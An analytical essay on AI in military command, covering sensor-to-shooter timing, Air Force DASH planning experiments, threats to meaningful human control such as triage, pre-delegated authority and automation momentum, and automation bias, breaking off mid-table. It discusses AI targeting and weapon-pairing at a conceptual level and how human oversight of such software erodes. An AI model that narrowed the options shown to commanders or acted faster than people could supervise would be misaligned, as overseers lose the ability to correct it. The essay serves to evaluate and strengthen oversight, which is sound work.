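Sensor-to-shooter time may exclude much of the work on a target. For a building, analysts may first spend days on target development, finding out what the building is for, who uses it and what destroying it would achieve. If this takes two days before the 110-minute strike, the faster decision saves about 1% of the total time. The measure also excludes identification if timing starts only after someone has established that the object is a launcher. Analysts could then halve the time they spend on identification, and make more mistakes, without changing the reported figure.

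Lawyers and specialists in civilian harm may review a strike before the sensor-to-shooter timing starts, while it is under way, or not at all. A force that has approved a list of targets in advance will look faster than one that checks for civilians on the day, even if both spend the same total time on review. The test range at Yuma has no residents to check for, so times recorded there can't show how long a careful review would take in a town.

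Most published sensor-to-shooter times exclude damage assessment. At a later 4th Division exercise, Ivy Sting 2, soldiers made the decision to fire, and AI compared images from before and after the strike to verify the hit, according to ASDNews' *How NGC2 Is Expanding the Battlefield Network at Ivy Sting 2* (2025). This could speed up damage assessment, but the same AI models had also helped to find the target, so they might confirm a hit on the wrong object. An independent source would be a better check.

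The most serious problem with sensor-to-shooter time is that it doesn't measure whether the strike hit the right object. A mistaken strike takes as long as a correct one, or less time if the crew skipped the check that would have stopped it.

Sensor-to-shooter time also measures only one side's speed, although decision advantage is relative to what an enemy can do. Murray recognised this when he said that tens of minutes had probably been good enough against an opponent like Iraq but would not be against Russia or China.

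### How a target figure changes behaviour

These omissions matter more if commanders turn the measure into a goal. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people have to meet it. A brigade ordered to get below 60 seconds could buy better radios, but it could also log a detection only once the analyst is certain, choose targets in the open, keep its guns loaded and pointed at the right valley, or leave out failed missions. Officers would also have a reason not to wait for a second image, because waiting would raise the average. These are predictions from incentives, and the accounts of the Army's exercises contain no accusation that a unit has done this. But people have reasons to try when senior officers are watching and billions of dollars of future purchases are at stake.

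### Keeping the measure in better company

Defenders of sensor-to-shooter time can point to delays that timing each step has already revealed, such as a message sitting in a queue for eight minutes or people telephoning each other about something software could check. It is also a better way to judge a programme than whether its software arrives on schedule. Probasco credits part of Maven's success to General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps and judged the developers by how efficient targeting became, which left them free to change direction. For artillery, the time can matter in itself. Colonel Charles Brown, who commanded the guns at Ivy Sting 1, told Heininger that each second saved reduces the risk to his formation, which is true against an enemy whose radars trace shells back to the gun.

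This is a good reason to keep sensor-to-shooter time as a measure and to publish which events start and end the timing, but not to use the measure alone. Four additions would make it much more informative.

**Error rate.** Testers should count strikes on the wrong object and real targets that the force wrongly rejected. They would need to put decoys and civilian vehicles on the range and vary the conditions. Soldiers told Probasco that one of their algorithms had become less accurate when the weather changed, a problem that timing the strikes would not have revealed. Errors are also harder to measure than times. A force that hits the wrong object in 5% of its strikes still has a 36% chance of completing 20 strikes without a mistake, so a short, flawless demonstration is weak evidence of a low error rate.

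A unit should report its slowest sensor-to-shooter times and the missions it never completed, because the median and average can obscure long delays. If nine missions take 20 seconds each and a tenth takes 30 minutes because a link failed, the median is 20 seconds and the average is more than three minutes, but the troops under fire from the launcher targeted in the tenth mission wait the full half-hour.

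To measure how it performs with links cut, the force should repeat the same missions with its satellite link jammed, and then with no network at all. This matters especially for a cell of 20 people doing the work of 2,000, because they can't go back to doing it by hand.

Testers could record the share of fleeting targets that the force correctly strikes before they leave. This measure comes closest to decision advantage because striking a target sooner than necessary doesn't raise the score, and neither does striking the wrong one.

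Pentagon briefings reviewed by GAO state that CJADC2 is not "primarily sensor-to-shooter", and a senior Air Force official told the auditors that people now largely regard the original slogan of connecting every sensor to every shooter as unrealistic. But the department had not replaced sensor-to-shooter time with another measure. In April 2025 GAO found that it had no framework for tracking progress towards its goals, and recommended that it create one. The department partly agreed, and replied that its process for managing related programmes together would give the Secretary of Defense the necessary information as it matured. GAO's web page for the audit lists the recommendation as open.

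An independent tester, such as the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), would also help. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes the office's task as providing "timely, rigorous, and independent evaluations" of weapons and other systems. Its staff could place the targets without telling the unit where they are, decide when to jam the network and time the unit's response. The Army showed at Ivy Sting 1 that it can fire the old and new systems side by side, so much of what such a test needs is already in place.

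## Experiments with AI-generated courses of action

The Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) is a series of Air Force experiments that compare people planning alone with people using AI. The Air Force has reported on both speed and quality in DASH, whereas the Army's published times do not show whether its strikes were right. DASH is probably the most direct public evidence on premise 2, that AI support shortens decisions without making them worse. The results support the premise for small, well-defined planning problems with good data. They are weaker evidence about a commander's final choice, because the published figures are mostly about the options that software produced.

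The 805th Combat Training Squadron hosts the DASH events in an unclassified office in Las Vegas, where companies and allies can take part easily. The military participants are mostly air battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign their tasks. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 types of decision, 13 of them in battle management, according to DefenseScoop. Each event in 2025 tested software for one of those 13.

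### Three rounds in 2025

In April 2025 four companies and a team of the squadron's own programmers built tools for American and Canadian battle managers to work out which responses to an object were possible, permissible and desirable, from attacking it to rescuing or resupplying it. The battle managers first went through a combat scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an Air Force press release, reports that the average decision time fell seven-fold. It also reports that the software responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and generated three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error".

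Six companies and an Air Force team took part in DASH 2 in July. Their software had to find the best available weapon for an identified target, which might mean combining two aircraft with different weapons, an intelligence aircraft and a data link. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiments, gave the main results in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. The machines made recommendations 16 times faster than people and produced 30 times as many solutions. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The software ranked its recommendations by the commander's intent and the changing situation. Error rates again matched those of people. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said a single fix would have raised this above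 90%.

Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the same programme, was more cautious, saying in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that the AI's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. He blamed the two-week development period and expected later versions to do better.

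Claude's warning is compatible with Ohlund's error rates. Suppose people and software both get 80% of their plans right. A staff that writes ten plans produces two bad ones, while software that writes 300 produces 60. Someone then has to catch thirty times as many mistakes, and finding the subtle ones takes an expert.

The September round, DASH 3, was the first to ask for whole courses of action, including supporting aircraft, routes, fuel and timing. Six companies and a squadron team worked with American, Canadian and British operators on problems that ranged from the ordinary, such as planning an air strike, to the obscure, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship adrift. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took around 19 minutes and that 48% of their options were "viable and tactically valid". AI systems generated options in under a minute,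 and 97% of the best tool's options met the same standard. This is the strongest result in the series because the software was better as well as faster.

The speed figures are hard to reconcile. In DASH 2, by Claude's account, people produced three options in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense compared the time per option and got a 400-fold difference. Comparing only the time to deliver a set of options gives a 120-fold difference, while Ohlund's figure was 16-fold. For DASH 3 he gave both "under one minute" and "up to 90% faster", which would be nearly two minutes. Neither officer explained which steps he was timing. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, described some of the software's outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave people a good start. A figure for the software alone leaves out the time needed to finish those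 plans.

### The 2026 rounds

In May 2026 the Air Force joined tools for all three tasks into one process and called the event MASH, adding "Multi" to the front of the old name. One tool recommended actions, the next matched weapons to them, and a third built the courses of action. Captain Adam Sochia said a single tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the software they could do five or six in that time. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports that the volume and quality of the courses of action rose remarkably in the second week, but gives no figures for quality. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said the data were still being analyzed.

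Quality matters more in a chain, because each tool works from the previous one's output. If three tools are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. At 97% each, all three are right 91% of the time. These figures are not predictions for MASH, since a person or a later tool may catch an early mistake, but they show why the scores of separate tools are a poor guide to how well the whole process works.

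In another DASH in July 2026, a member of the Space Force led the crew and the rules of engagement changed during the scenario. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley again reports no measurements of speed or quality. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are more like those of real command but harder to score, because experienced officers may disagree about which plan is sound.

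The official notice for that event, the U.S. Air Force's *Decision Advantage Sprint for Human Machine Teaming (DASH) Event* (2026), quotes the Pentagon's CJADC2 Campaign Plan 2030, which defines decision advantage as "the ability to consistently make better, timelier decisions than the adversary". This definition restores the word "better", which some advocates had dropped. But DASH compares American and allied crews with and without software, so it can show that their planning has improved but not that it is better than an adversary's.

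### How much weight the scores can bear

The Air Force evaluated the options itself. The 805th helped to create the scenarios, entered its own team of programmers, and analysed the results, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which is not independent of the Air Force, also collected data on the operators. Henley's releases do not identify the people who judged whether an option was valid, or indicate whether they knew which options came from software. A judge who has watched a tool improve for two weeks may unintentionally score it generously. Putting every plan in the same format and shuffling them would be an easy way to reduce this risk.

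The order of the trials also favoured the software, because crews worked without it first and had practised on similar problems by the time they used it. Sochia's comparison has the same weakness, because his team had an extra week of experience when it used the tool. Practice is unlikely to explain all of a seven-fold gain, but it could explain some of it. The Air Force could measure the effect of practice by having some crews repeat the exercise without the software.

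The developers also tuned their tools to the task. They watched the crews' first attempt, tested their code on similar scenarios, and took advice from battle managers who often sat beside them. This is a sensible way to build software and explains how teams achieved so much in two weeks, but it is a poor test of how the software would handle a problem nobody had prepared it for.

Ohlund volunteered more cautions about DASH 3 in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put the operators under stress and outside their normal training. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents, including tables of missile and jammer performance, and people forgot or misremembered details that the best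 tools retained. The company behind the 97% score had also reworked the spreadsheets and text into a form its software could use. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

The 48% therefore does not measure how well an experienced staff does its usual work, but it may be a fair guide to the work that JADC2 would create. A battle manager who can call on an Army missile battery, a destroyer and a satellite will often deal with unfamiliar systems. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger said after DASH 2 that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' weapons. Software that stores every table would help him, even if it added little for a specialist.

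Comparing the best of seven tools with typical human performance also overstates the software's advantage. If seven tools each get 80% of plans right in the long run and judges score 20 plans from each, the top score will average about 91% by luck alone. Luck can't explain the whole gap in DASH 3, though. If all seven tools had been no better than the human 48%, the top score would average only about 63%. The Air Force could resolve this by publishing every team's score and the number of plans behind it.

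The test would be harder if an adversary interfered with the software. DASH 2 used a simulated enemy, but none of Henley's releases describes anyone jamming the tools or feeding them false data. In DASH 3, organisers supplied the weather and announced events such as airfield closures. In earlier rounds, some tools had given wrong answers because the Air Force hadn't supplied weather data, which a person would have considered automatically. A tool fed false data could fail in the same way, by producing a plan that is valid for the data it received.

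### Language models and the problem of scoring

Henley's releases don't specify which DASH tools used large language models, but researchers have tried these models on similar work. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) describes COA-GPT, a system in which a commander enters mission information as text or images and receives courses of action within seconds. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) warned about the models' poor reasoning and cited earlier research that recommended using such models only to aid human operators. Models now reason much better, but false data can still mislead them.

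A tactically valid plan may also be unlawful. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tests for legal risk and moral harm, which DASH's published scores do not report separately. It simulates conflicts in which one model plays every nation. On each turn the model writes private reasoning and selects actions, and the evaluation covers the actions. The models tested, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, are now well behind the best available, and the researchers do not claim that their results prove how private military versions would behave.

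If software produces thousands of plans, officers can't grade them all, and the obvious shortcut is to have another model grade them. Wang and colleagues warned in the title of a 2024 paper that large language models "are not fair evaluators". *Thumb on the scale* (2026) draws on the practices of wargame umpires to improve AI grading. This is sensible because umpires have long had to judge plans without a single correct answer. Shared tests such as *MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of operational planning, could also help outsiders compare models, which they can't do with DASH because its companies are anonymous.

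### Producing options and choosing among them

In DASH 2, each of the two tools produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems, or roughly 300 per problem. A battle manager facing 20 problems in an hour has three minutes for each, or 0.6 seconds per solution. Nobody can compare plans at that rate, so in practice people choose from the top of the software's ranked list.

The benefit of having so many options therefore depends on how accurate the ranking is. Suppose the quality of the options follows a bell curve, measured in standard deviations above the average. The expected quality of the best option then grows slowly as the number of options rises. If the ranking has a correlation *r* with true quality, where 1 is perfect and 0 is random, the expected quality of the top-ranked option is *r* times that of the best option.

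| Number of options | Perfect ranking | Weak ranking (*r* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 0.61 |
| 300 | 2.88 | 0.86 |

An officer who can reliably pick the best of three plans does about as well as software that ranks 300 weakly. Better ranking can also help more than extra options. With 30 options, raising *r* from 0.3 to 0.6 would give 1.23, compared with 0.86 for 300 options at *r* = 0.3. DASH's published results don't include a measure of how well the tools ranked their options.

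The calculation assumes that the options are independent, which favors the software. Five aircraft, four weapons, five routes and three departure times make 300 combinations, but a commander would probably regard most of them as versions of a few plans. If all 300 depend on the same tanker aircraft and it breaks down, they will all fail.

Ohlund reasonably answers that nobody expects to use every option. A bomber may be able to approach from several directions, each with different risks and support, and a force that has already worked out the alternatives can switch when the situation changes. Software can also suggest options people would have missed. Mucheberger said that he would automatically have thought of a reconnaissance aircraft for one kind of task, when a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. These benefits are real, but they come from having a few options that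 differ in important ways, and five such plans would help a commander more than 300 variations on one.

Officials also use "loop" in a way that can hide who is choosing. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund described a human on the loop as someone who makes "some final decisions" after the computer has made all the recommendations and triaged, prioritised and sequenced them. By the usual definition this person is still in the loop, but the computer has already done most of the choosing. For weapons outside a battle manager's authority, the shortlist, which Ohlund calls a "menu of decisions", then goes to a more senior commander.

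A future DASH could compare the two approaches directly by giving some crews three distinct plans and others a ranked list of 300. Organisers could put a subtly flawed plan at the top of some lists to see whether people rely too much on the ranking. They would time each crew until it chose a plan, and judges who didn't know which crews had received which options would score only that plan.

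## How speed can shorten deliberation and move choices into software

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote him in *Beyond Targeting* (2026), a study for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Both claims can be true while people decide less than they used to. An officer who approves a target makes the final decision, but may decide little if software chose the target and left out the alternatives, and the officer had only a minute to look. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* describes this risk as an erosion of meaningful human deliberation, which weakens human control.

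Premise 6, that people keep their judgment throughout, can fail in four ways without any officer giving up the right to decide. Reviewers may get less time for each decision, and software may remove options before a commander sees them. Superiors may grant authority in advance for a whole class of events, and processing may run faster than people can supervise it.

### Less time for each target

If twenty reviewers each work 12 hours without a break, they have 14,400 minutes in total, which allows 14.4 minutes for each of 1,000 targets or 1.4 minutes for each of 10,000. The headquarters would need 200 reviewers to give each of the 10,000 targets 14.4 minutes, and it probably bought the software partly to reduce the number of reviewers it needs.

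These averages can mislead because an obvious non-target, such as a tractor, doesn't need 14 minutes of review. If 9,500 of the 10,000 targets are easy and take 30 seconds each, the reviewers still have about 19 minutes for each of the other 500. The 18th Airborne Corps has a separate procedure for sensitive targets, which it can complete within two hours, according to the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. But this approach depends on someone sorting the targets correctly. If one in fifty of the targets sorted as easy is actually hard, 190 hard cases get 30 seconds each.

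The Army hopes to reach 1,000 decisions an hour. The corps also uses "1,000 decisions an hour" as the name of an exercise that checks whether its data are ready, and General Cogbill told a 2024 conference that these checks help it deal with AI inaccuracies, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications. Checking the data is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show that people can review targets carefully at that rate.

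The journalist Katrina Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of Maven at first but later changed his mind, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the software had flagged each target (GZERO Media reported her account in May 2026). He may have been right every time, but nobody could tell from the clicks alone whether he was still checking the targets.

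### The triage trap

Eli Talbert, an Army Reserve officer and data scientist, is concerned that AI-enabled workflows can determine which options reach a commander at all, a pattern he describes in *The Triage Trap*, an article for War on the Rocks (Talbert, 2026). He distinguishes this from automation bias, where a commander sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one because the software recommended it. It also differs from delegation, which settles who may decide but assumes that this person can see the options. Reminding commanders to be sceptical of the recommended target would not help much in the triage trap, because they never see the alternatives.

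Talbert saw a small version of this in a training exercise, where he played on the enemy side. His team's AI was monitoring hotel cameras when an opponent left by a side exit, wearing a simple disguise and keeping his head down. The software gave that camera's feed lower priority and moved more confident matches from other cameras up. An analyst rewound the footage only after another sensor suggested the man had left, and recognised him by his uneven walk. Talbert offers this as an illustration rather than proof. The team could recover from the mistake because the footage still existed and the analyst had a reason to look at it.

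One reply is that commanders never saw everything anyway. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that drones over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes recorded around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a day of its imagery. Using software that misses some targets may still be much better than leaving footage unwatched. Human staffs also filter what commanders see. For example, a colonel who dislikes an option can leave it off a briefing slide.

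The reply is largely right about the volume of data, but software doesn't filter it the way a colonel does. A commander can ask the colonel what he left out and why, and another colonel would probably have left out something else. Headquarters that use the same model are prone to miss the same things, which an enemy can exploit. Talbert cites reports of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which decoy artillery drew strikes away from the real forces.

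He is concerned about deliberate strikes, where a mistake might break the law or widen the war and there is usually time to look at a second option. He doesn't want every decision slowed down, because defending against missiles and drone swarms may require machines to act faster than people can.

### Authority granted in advance

The bundled authorities that the department proposed in 2022 would move human judgment earlier. Air defence crews have worked this way for decades. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the Patriot and Aegis systems of the 1980s could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators activated that mode. The operators judged a class of events in advance, and the system checked whether each radar track belonged to that class. This works well for ballistic missiles, which resemble one another in the relevant ways, but less well for aircraft, because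 some carry passengers.

Manson describes a much broader class in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), a podcast conversation with Bateman. She had heard it argued that in a war in the western Pacific, commercial ships would have had time to leave, so American forces could treat everything in a given area of sea as hostile. An algorithm would then only need to detect that something was there, without identifying the ship.

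Drawing that box is a real human judgment, and an officer who spends a week on it may do better than a crew making hundreds of hurried choices. But the judgment depends on a prediction that all the civilians will have left. A fishing boat with a broken engine could still be inside the box after the officer signs the order, and nobody would know unless someone checked individual vessels.

Some writers regard this shift as a new form of human control. A Breaking Defense (2026) opinion article on SYNTHComm, a command concept, argues that human influence "remains present through design, configuration, and accountability structures". Software would adapt quickly to local conditions within the commander's intent and policy limits, which would change slowly. An article from INSS, a research institute at the National Defense University, similarly describes "human-near-the-loop" control, in which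 people influence the framing, thresholds and intent rather than each action. People keep some influence under these approaches, but only over situations they foresaw.

### Processing that outruns supervision

A March 2026 paper hosted by NATO's lessons-learned centre uses the term "automation momentum" for processing that gets ahead of the people supervising it. Work continues whether or not anyone has checked the previous step, whereas a hurried reviewer whose approval is required can still hold up a strike by refusing to click.

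If software starts an action every five seconds and a human supervisor on the loop needs 40 seconds to notice an error, understand it and stop the system, eight more actions start in that time. An upgrade that doubles the software's speed raises the number to 16, even though the supervisor is just as careful.

The same thing can happen in a headquarters where every strike needs approval. One program identifies a vehicle as a launcher, another builds a plan around it, and a third warns nearby units. By the time an analyst rejects the identification, three staffs may have acted on it, and the analyst has to persuade them all to start again.

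Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, add that checking a new tool uses up some of the time it saves, so people in a hurry will be tempted to stop checking. They also say that reports of a strike's effects may come back through the same data systems that informed the decision. A commander could then infer success from the software's model without anyone observing the result. The paper gives no measurements or cases, but the problem is plausible, since at Ivy Sting 2 the same AI models helped to find the target and verify the hit.

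### Who makes the choices upstream

Any software that detects targets needs a threshold, the level of confidence at which it flags an object to a person. Suppose a day's images contain 200 real launchers among a great many lorries and barns, and the twenty reviewers have their usual 14,400 minutes:

| Threshold | Objects flagged | Real launchers among them | Launchers nobody sees | Review time per object |
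|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 150 | 120 | 80 | 96 minutes |
| Low | 990 | 190 | 10 | 14.5 minutes |

The high threshold gives reviewers plenty of time, but they never see 80 of the launchers, so even careful review can't find them. The low threshold shows them nearly every launcher, along with 800 false alarms they have to catch. Whoever sets the threshold decides, for every image, how bad it is to miss a launcher compared with the risk of bombing a barn mistaken for one.

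Several organisations share the upstream work in Maven. CSIS reports that from 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produced the models that recognise objects in images, while the Pentagon's digital and AI office managed the functions that handle text. Palantir integrated the software. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense ordered oversight of the Maven Smart System to move entirely to the digital and AI office. Probasco found that another contractor, ECS Federal, brought in and sometimes removed companies that supplied algorithms, and that soldiers could select which algorithms to use.

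Soldiers can influence the training data too. Manson says that when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms performed poorly with snow and tanks, so the American targeting staff who used them gathered more satellite images and had companies such as Microsoft retrain the models overnight. But a retrained model may make different mistakes, when reviewers have only just learned the old ones.

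Ranking rules are easier to overlook, but an officer who takes the first option on a ranked list accepts someone else's judgment about what matters most. Maven can propose and rank the aircraft or other weapons available for a strike, and CSIS mentions time to strike, distance and fuel as factors that users can compare. The interface can also show where civilians are, but their locations don't affect the order of a list sorted by time to strike.

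People also have to define the target categories. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes target-recognition software, still in development, that would let operators define a set of targets and a "kill box" in which to look for them. If the set is "military vehicles", somebody has to make sure it excludes army ambulances.

Annett and Giordano warn that spreading authority across designers, commanders and operators makes it harder to establish who was responsible for an outcome. Commanders could avoid this by signing off on software thresholds, as they already do with rules of engagement. But a threshold looks like a technical setting, so people may not think to ask them to.

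### Prediction and judgment

Setting a threshold combines prediction and judgment, which the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay want to keep apart. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) defines prediction as filling in missing information from the available data, and judgment as specifying the payoffs, or what each outcome is worth. In the earlier example of the launcher at the edge of town, the officer's 70% or 90% accuracy was a matter of prediction, while scoring a wrong strike at −1 or −5 was a judgment. Changing that score alone made the early strike worse than holding fire.

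They argue that AI makes prediction cheaper and so makes judgment more valuable, just as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. Each new prediction gives someone another occasion to decide what is worth doing about it. They expect the best division of labour to depend on the data and on how difficult the judgment is:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clearly defined judgment** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics | Automation is risky, as with targeting errors |
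| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

They also expect enemies to make the judgments harder, for instance by presenting more morally fraught targets to a force that has become good at finding ordinary ones.

Their argument shows that armies will need more judgment, but armies may not supply it. A headquarters could cut its staff just as the number of difficult choices rises. In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) find that in complex environments the effect of better prediction on the importance of judgment depends heavily on whether it allows decisions to be automated. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021), in a passage from *Prediction and Judgment* quoted on the website OODA Loop, describe AI's overall effect on decision-making as "indeterminate".

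The line between the two tasks has also become less clear since 2020, because software can now draft and rank whole courses of action. If the commander doesn't provide a standard for a good plan, the software will apply whatever standard its training and instructions contain. It will then have supplied part of the judgment without anyone deciding that it should.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) gives a reason to keep people involved even when the prediction is right. A targeting system may correctly identify enemy combatants but miss something that raises doubts about attacking them. Philosophers discuss "naked soldier" cases, such as an enemy soldier bathing in a river. The law allows a sniper to shoot him, but many snipers would not. The paper contends that AI systems cannot have this kind of insight. That may be too strong, since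 current models can describe a man bathing and could raise the objection if asked, but an officer who sees only a box labelled "combatant" on a screen has no reason to ask.

### Whether people get the saved time

Many military users of AI expect it to give them more time for judgment. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and the founding director of Project Maven, said in a March 2026 interview that before such software existed, people spent about 3% of their time analysing data and 97% gathering it, according to CSIS. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco make a similar case about the joint air tasking cycle, which takes 72 hours to plan a day's flights. In one of their examples, a squadron has two aircraft and two pilots free, but planners must contact it to find out whether the pilots are qualified to use a particular missile, which software could look up without replacing anyone's judgment.

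Kahn points out that giving people more direct control can make things worse. Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the computer handles the take-off more reliably than they do. She thinks AI could, "in a perfect world", leave people more time for higher-level choices such as complying with the laws of war. She also warns that putting a human in the loop can create a false sense of security.

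How much human analysis each target gets depends on how a headquarters uses the time that software saves. If software raises the share of time spent on analysis from 3% to 50%, using Cukor's rough percentages, the same staff handling the same number of targets can give each one about 17 times as much analysis. With ten times as many targets, each gets about 1.7 times as much, and with fifty times as many, each gets only about a third of what it got before.

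Cutting staff uses up the saved time even faster. If the 2,000 people in the 2003 targeting cell had spent Cukor's 3% of their time on analysis, they would have done the work of 60 full-time analysts. The 20 people who matched that cell's performance could do at most a third as much, even if they spent all their time on analysis. This comparison doesn't measure what happened at the 18th Airborne Corps, because the percentage and the staff numbers come from different settings and software now does some of the analysis. But a headquarters that cuts enough staff can free nearly all of each remaining person's time for analysis and still end up with less human analysis in total.

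Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recognise this danger. They warn that leaders impressed by such software's speed may underestimate what complex judgments require, creating pressure to cut time and people. CSIS is more confident, writing that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour or the quality of judgment. It bases this on features such as human validation of the software's labels, but the presence of a validation button doesn't show how carefully people use it.

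To find out how the time is used, a headquarters would have to record its number of staff and targets, and the minutes people spend on the evidence for each target, before and after the software arrives. It should also record whether deadlines became shorter and how often commanders asked for an option the software hadn't shown them. The rejection rate alone would be hard to interpret, because reviewers may reject few targets either when the software is good or when they have stopped paying attention. Testers could tell which is happening by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

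If automation frees time for deliberation, reviewers should spend longer on difficult targets and catch at least as many planted errors as before. If they spend less time on each difficult target while the number of targets rises, the headquarters has used the time saved to process more targets. Counts of users or targets struck don't show which has happened.

### Mission command when the general can see everything

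Senior commanders may also use the saved time to direct their subordinates more closely. In *Mission (Command) Complete*, McGiffin (2024), an Army captain who was teaching at West Point, argues that mission command developed because headquarters were too far from the fighting to follow it and had to give authority to leaders who could. A network that gives a senior commander timely information and machine analysis removes much of that reason. Intermediate headquarters would become "extraneous and cumbersome", he writes, and autonomous platforms might replace some subordinate units and move command back up the chain. He presents this mainly as a change that doctrine has to accommodate, though he also thinks tactical commanders will need more freedom than mission command usually permits.

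McGiffin summarises American doctrine on mission command as resting on seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. A network can help with shared understanding, because a captain who sees the general's map needs less explanation of the plan. It does much less for trust, and it may discourage initiative, because a captain who knows the general is watching has a reason to wait for approval.

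Commanders have delegated partly because of distance, but also because the person on the spot often knows things that no sensor has recorded. A general's screen may show a clear road to a bridge when the captain has just heard from a farmer that the bridge is mined. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect leaders to centralise decisions that they can specify in advance and to let more people judge those that depend on local detail. They compare this with medicine, where some diagnoses lead straight to a treatment, while the treatment of diabetes or depression varies widely between patients. They therefore think junior soldiers will need more judgment, including the ability to tell when the data behind a prediction are unreliable.

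Both changes could happen at once. Senior officers and engineers would set the rules for routine cases, and a corporal would handle the exceptions, having had fewer routine cases to learn from.

A general who follows 60 companies over a 12-hour day has only 12 minutes for each. He can leave most of them alone, as mission command recommends, or use software to rank them by how much they need his attention. The ranking then helps determine which captains get to use their own judgment.

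## Automation bias and what has been measured in military users

A person who approves every strike can stop the software's mistakes only by noticing them. Automation bias, relying on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants, makes people less likely to notice. Critics of using AI to speed up command often cite this bias, and researchers have recently begun to test military users for it. They have found weaker bias than the critics might expect, but these experiments did not include the conditions in which over-reliance seems most likely, above all long use of software that is nearly always right.

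### Relying too much and too little

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows incorrect output, as when an analyst approves a strike on what the software labels a launcher although the image shows a lorry. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. An analyst might ignore a camera feed that the software hasn't flagged while a launcher drives across it. The omission counts as bias only if the analyst could have looked at the feed, unlike in Talbert's triage trap, where the software hides the option.

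Accepting a wrong recommendation isn't always a sign of bias. If software has been right in 95 of 100 similar cases and the analyst has no other information, accepting its answer is justified trust, even when the answer is wrong. It becomes automation bias if the analyst has a clear image and doesn't look at it, or relies on the software as heavily in snow as in the desert, where its record comes from. We therefore can't tell much from a single mistake unless we also know what the person could have checked.

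Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias. It means rejecting a machine's output even though it is more reliable than the alternative. The same officer can be prone to both, accepting routine recommendations without checking them and dismissing a correct one because it contradicts what he expects.

### Why people check a reliable system less

Better software may not reduce automation bias. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

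The likely reason is that checking finds fewer mistakes as a system improves. An analyst who checks every recommendation from a system with a 5% error rate finds a mistake about once in 20 checks. At 0.5%, it is one in 200, and an analyst with a long queue will be tempted to skip checks. Knowing the system well may not prevent this. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recount that Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tested the company's Autopilot in 2016 and admitted in an email that he had driven past exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. They also describe how reliance can erode the skill needed to step in. Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009 after the autopilot shut off and the crew stalled the aircraft, and some analysts worried that protective automation had left pilots too dependent on it.

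In a hypothetical example, software gives a headquarters 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Careful reviewers catch 30 of the wrong ones and let 20 through, while hurried reviewers catch 10 and let 40 through.

| | Recommendations | Wrong | Share of wrong ones caught | Wrong ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 1,000 | 50 | 60% | 20 |
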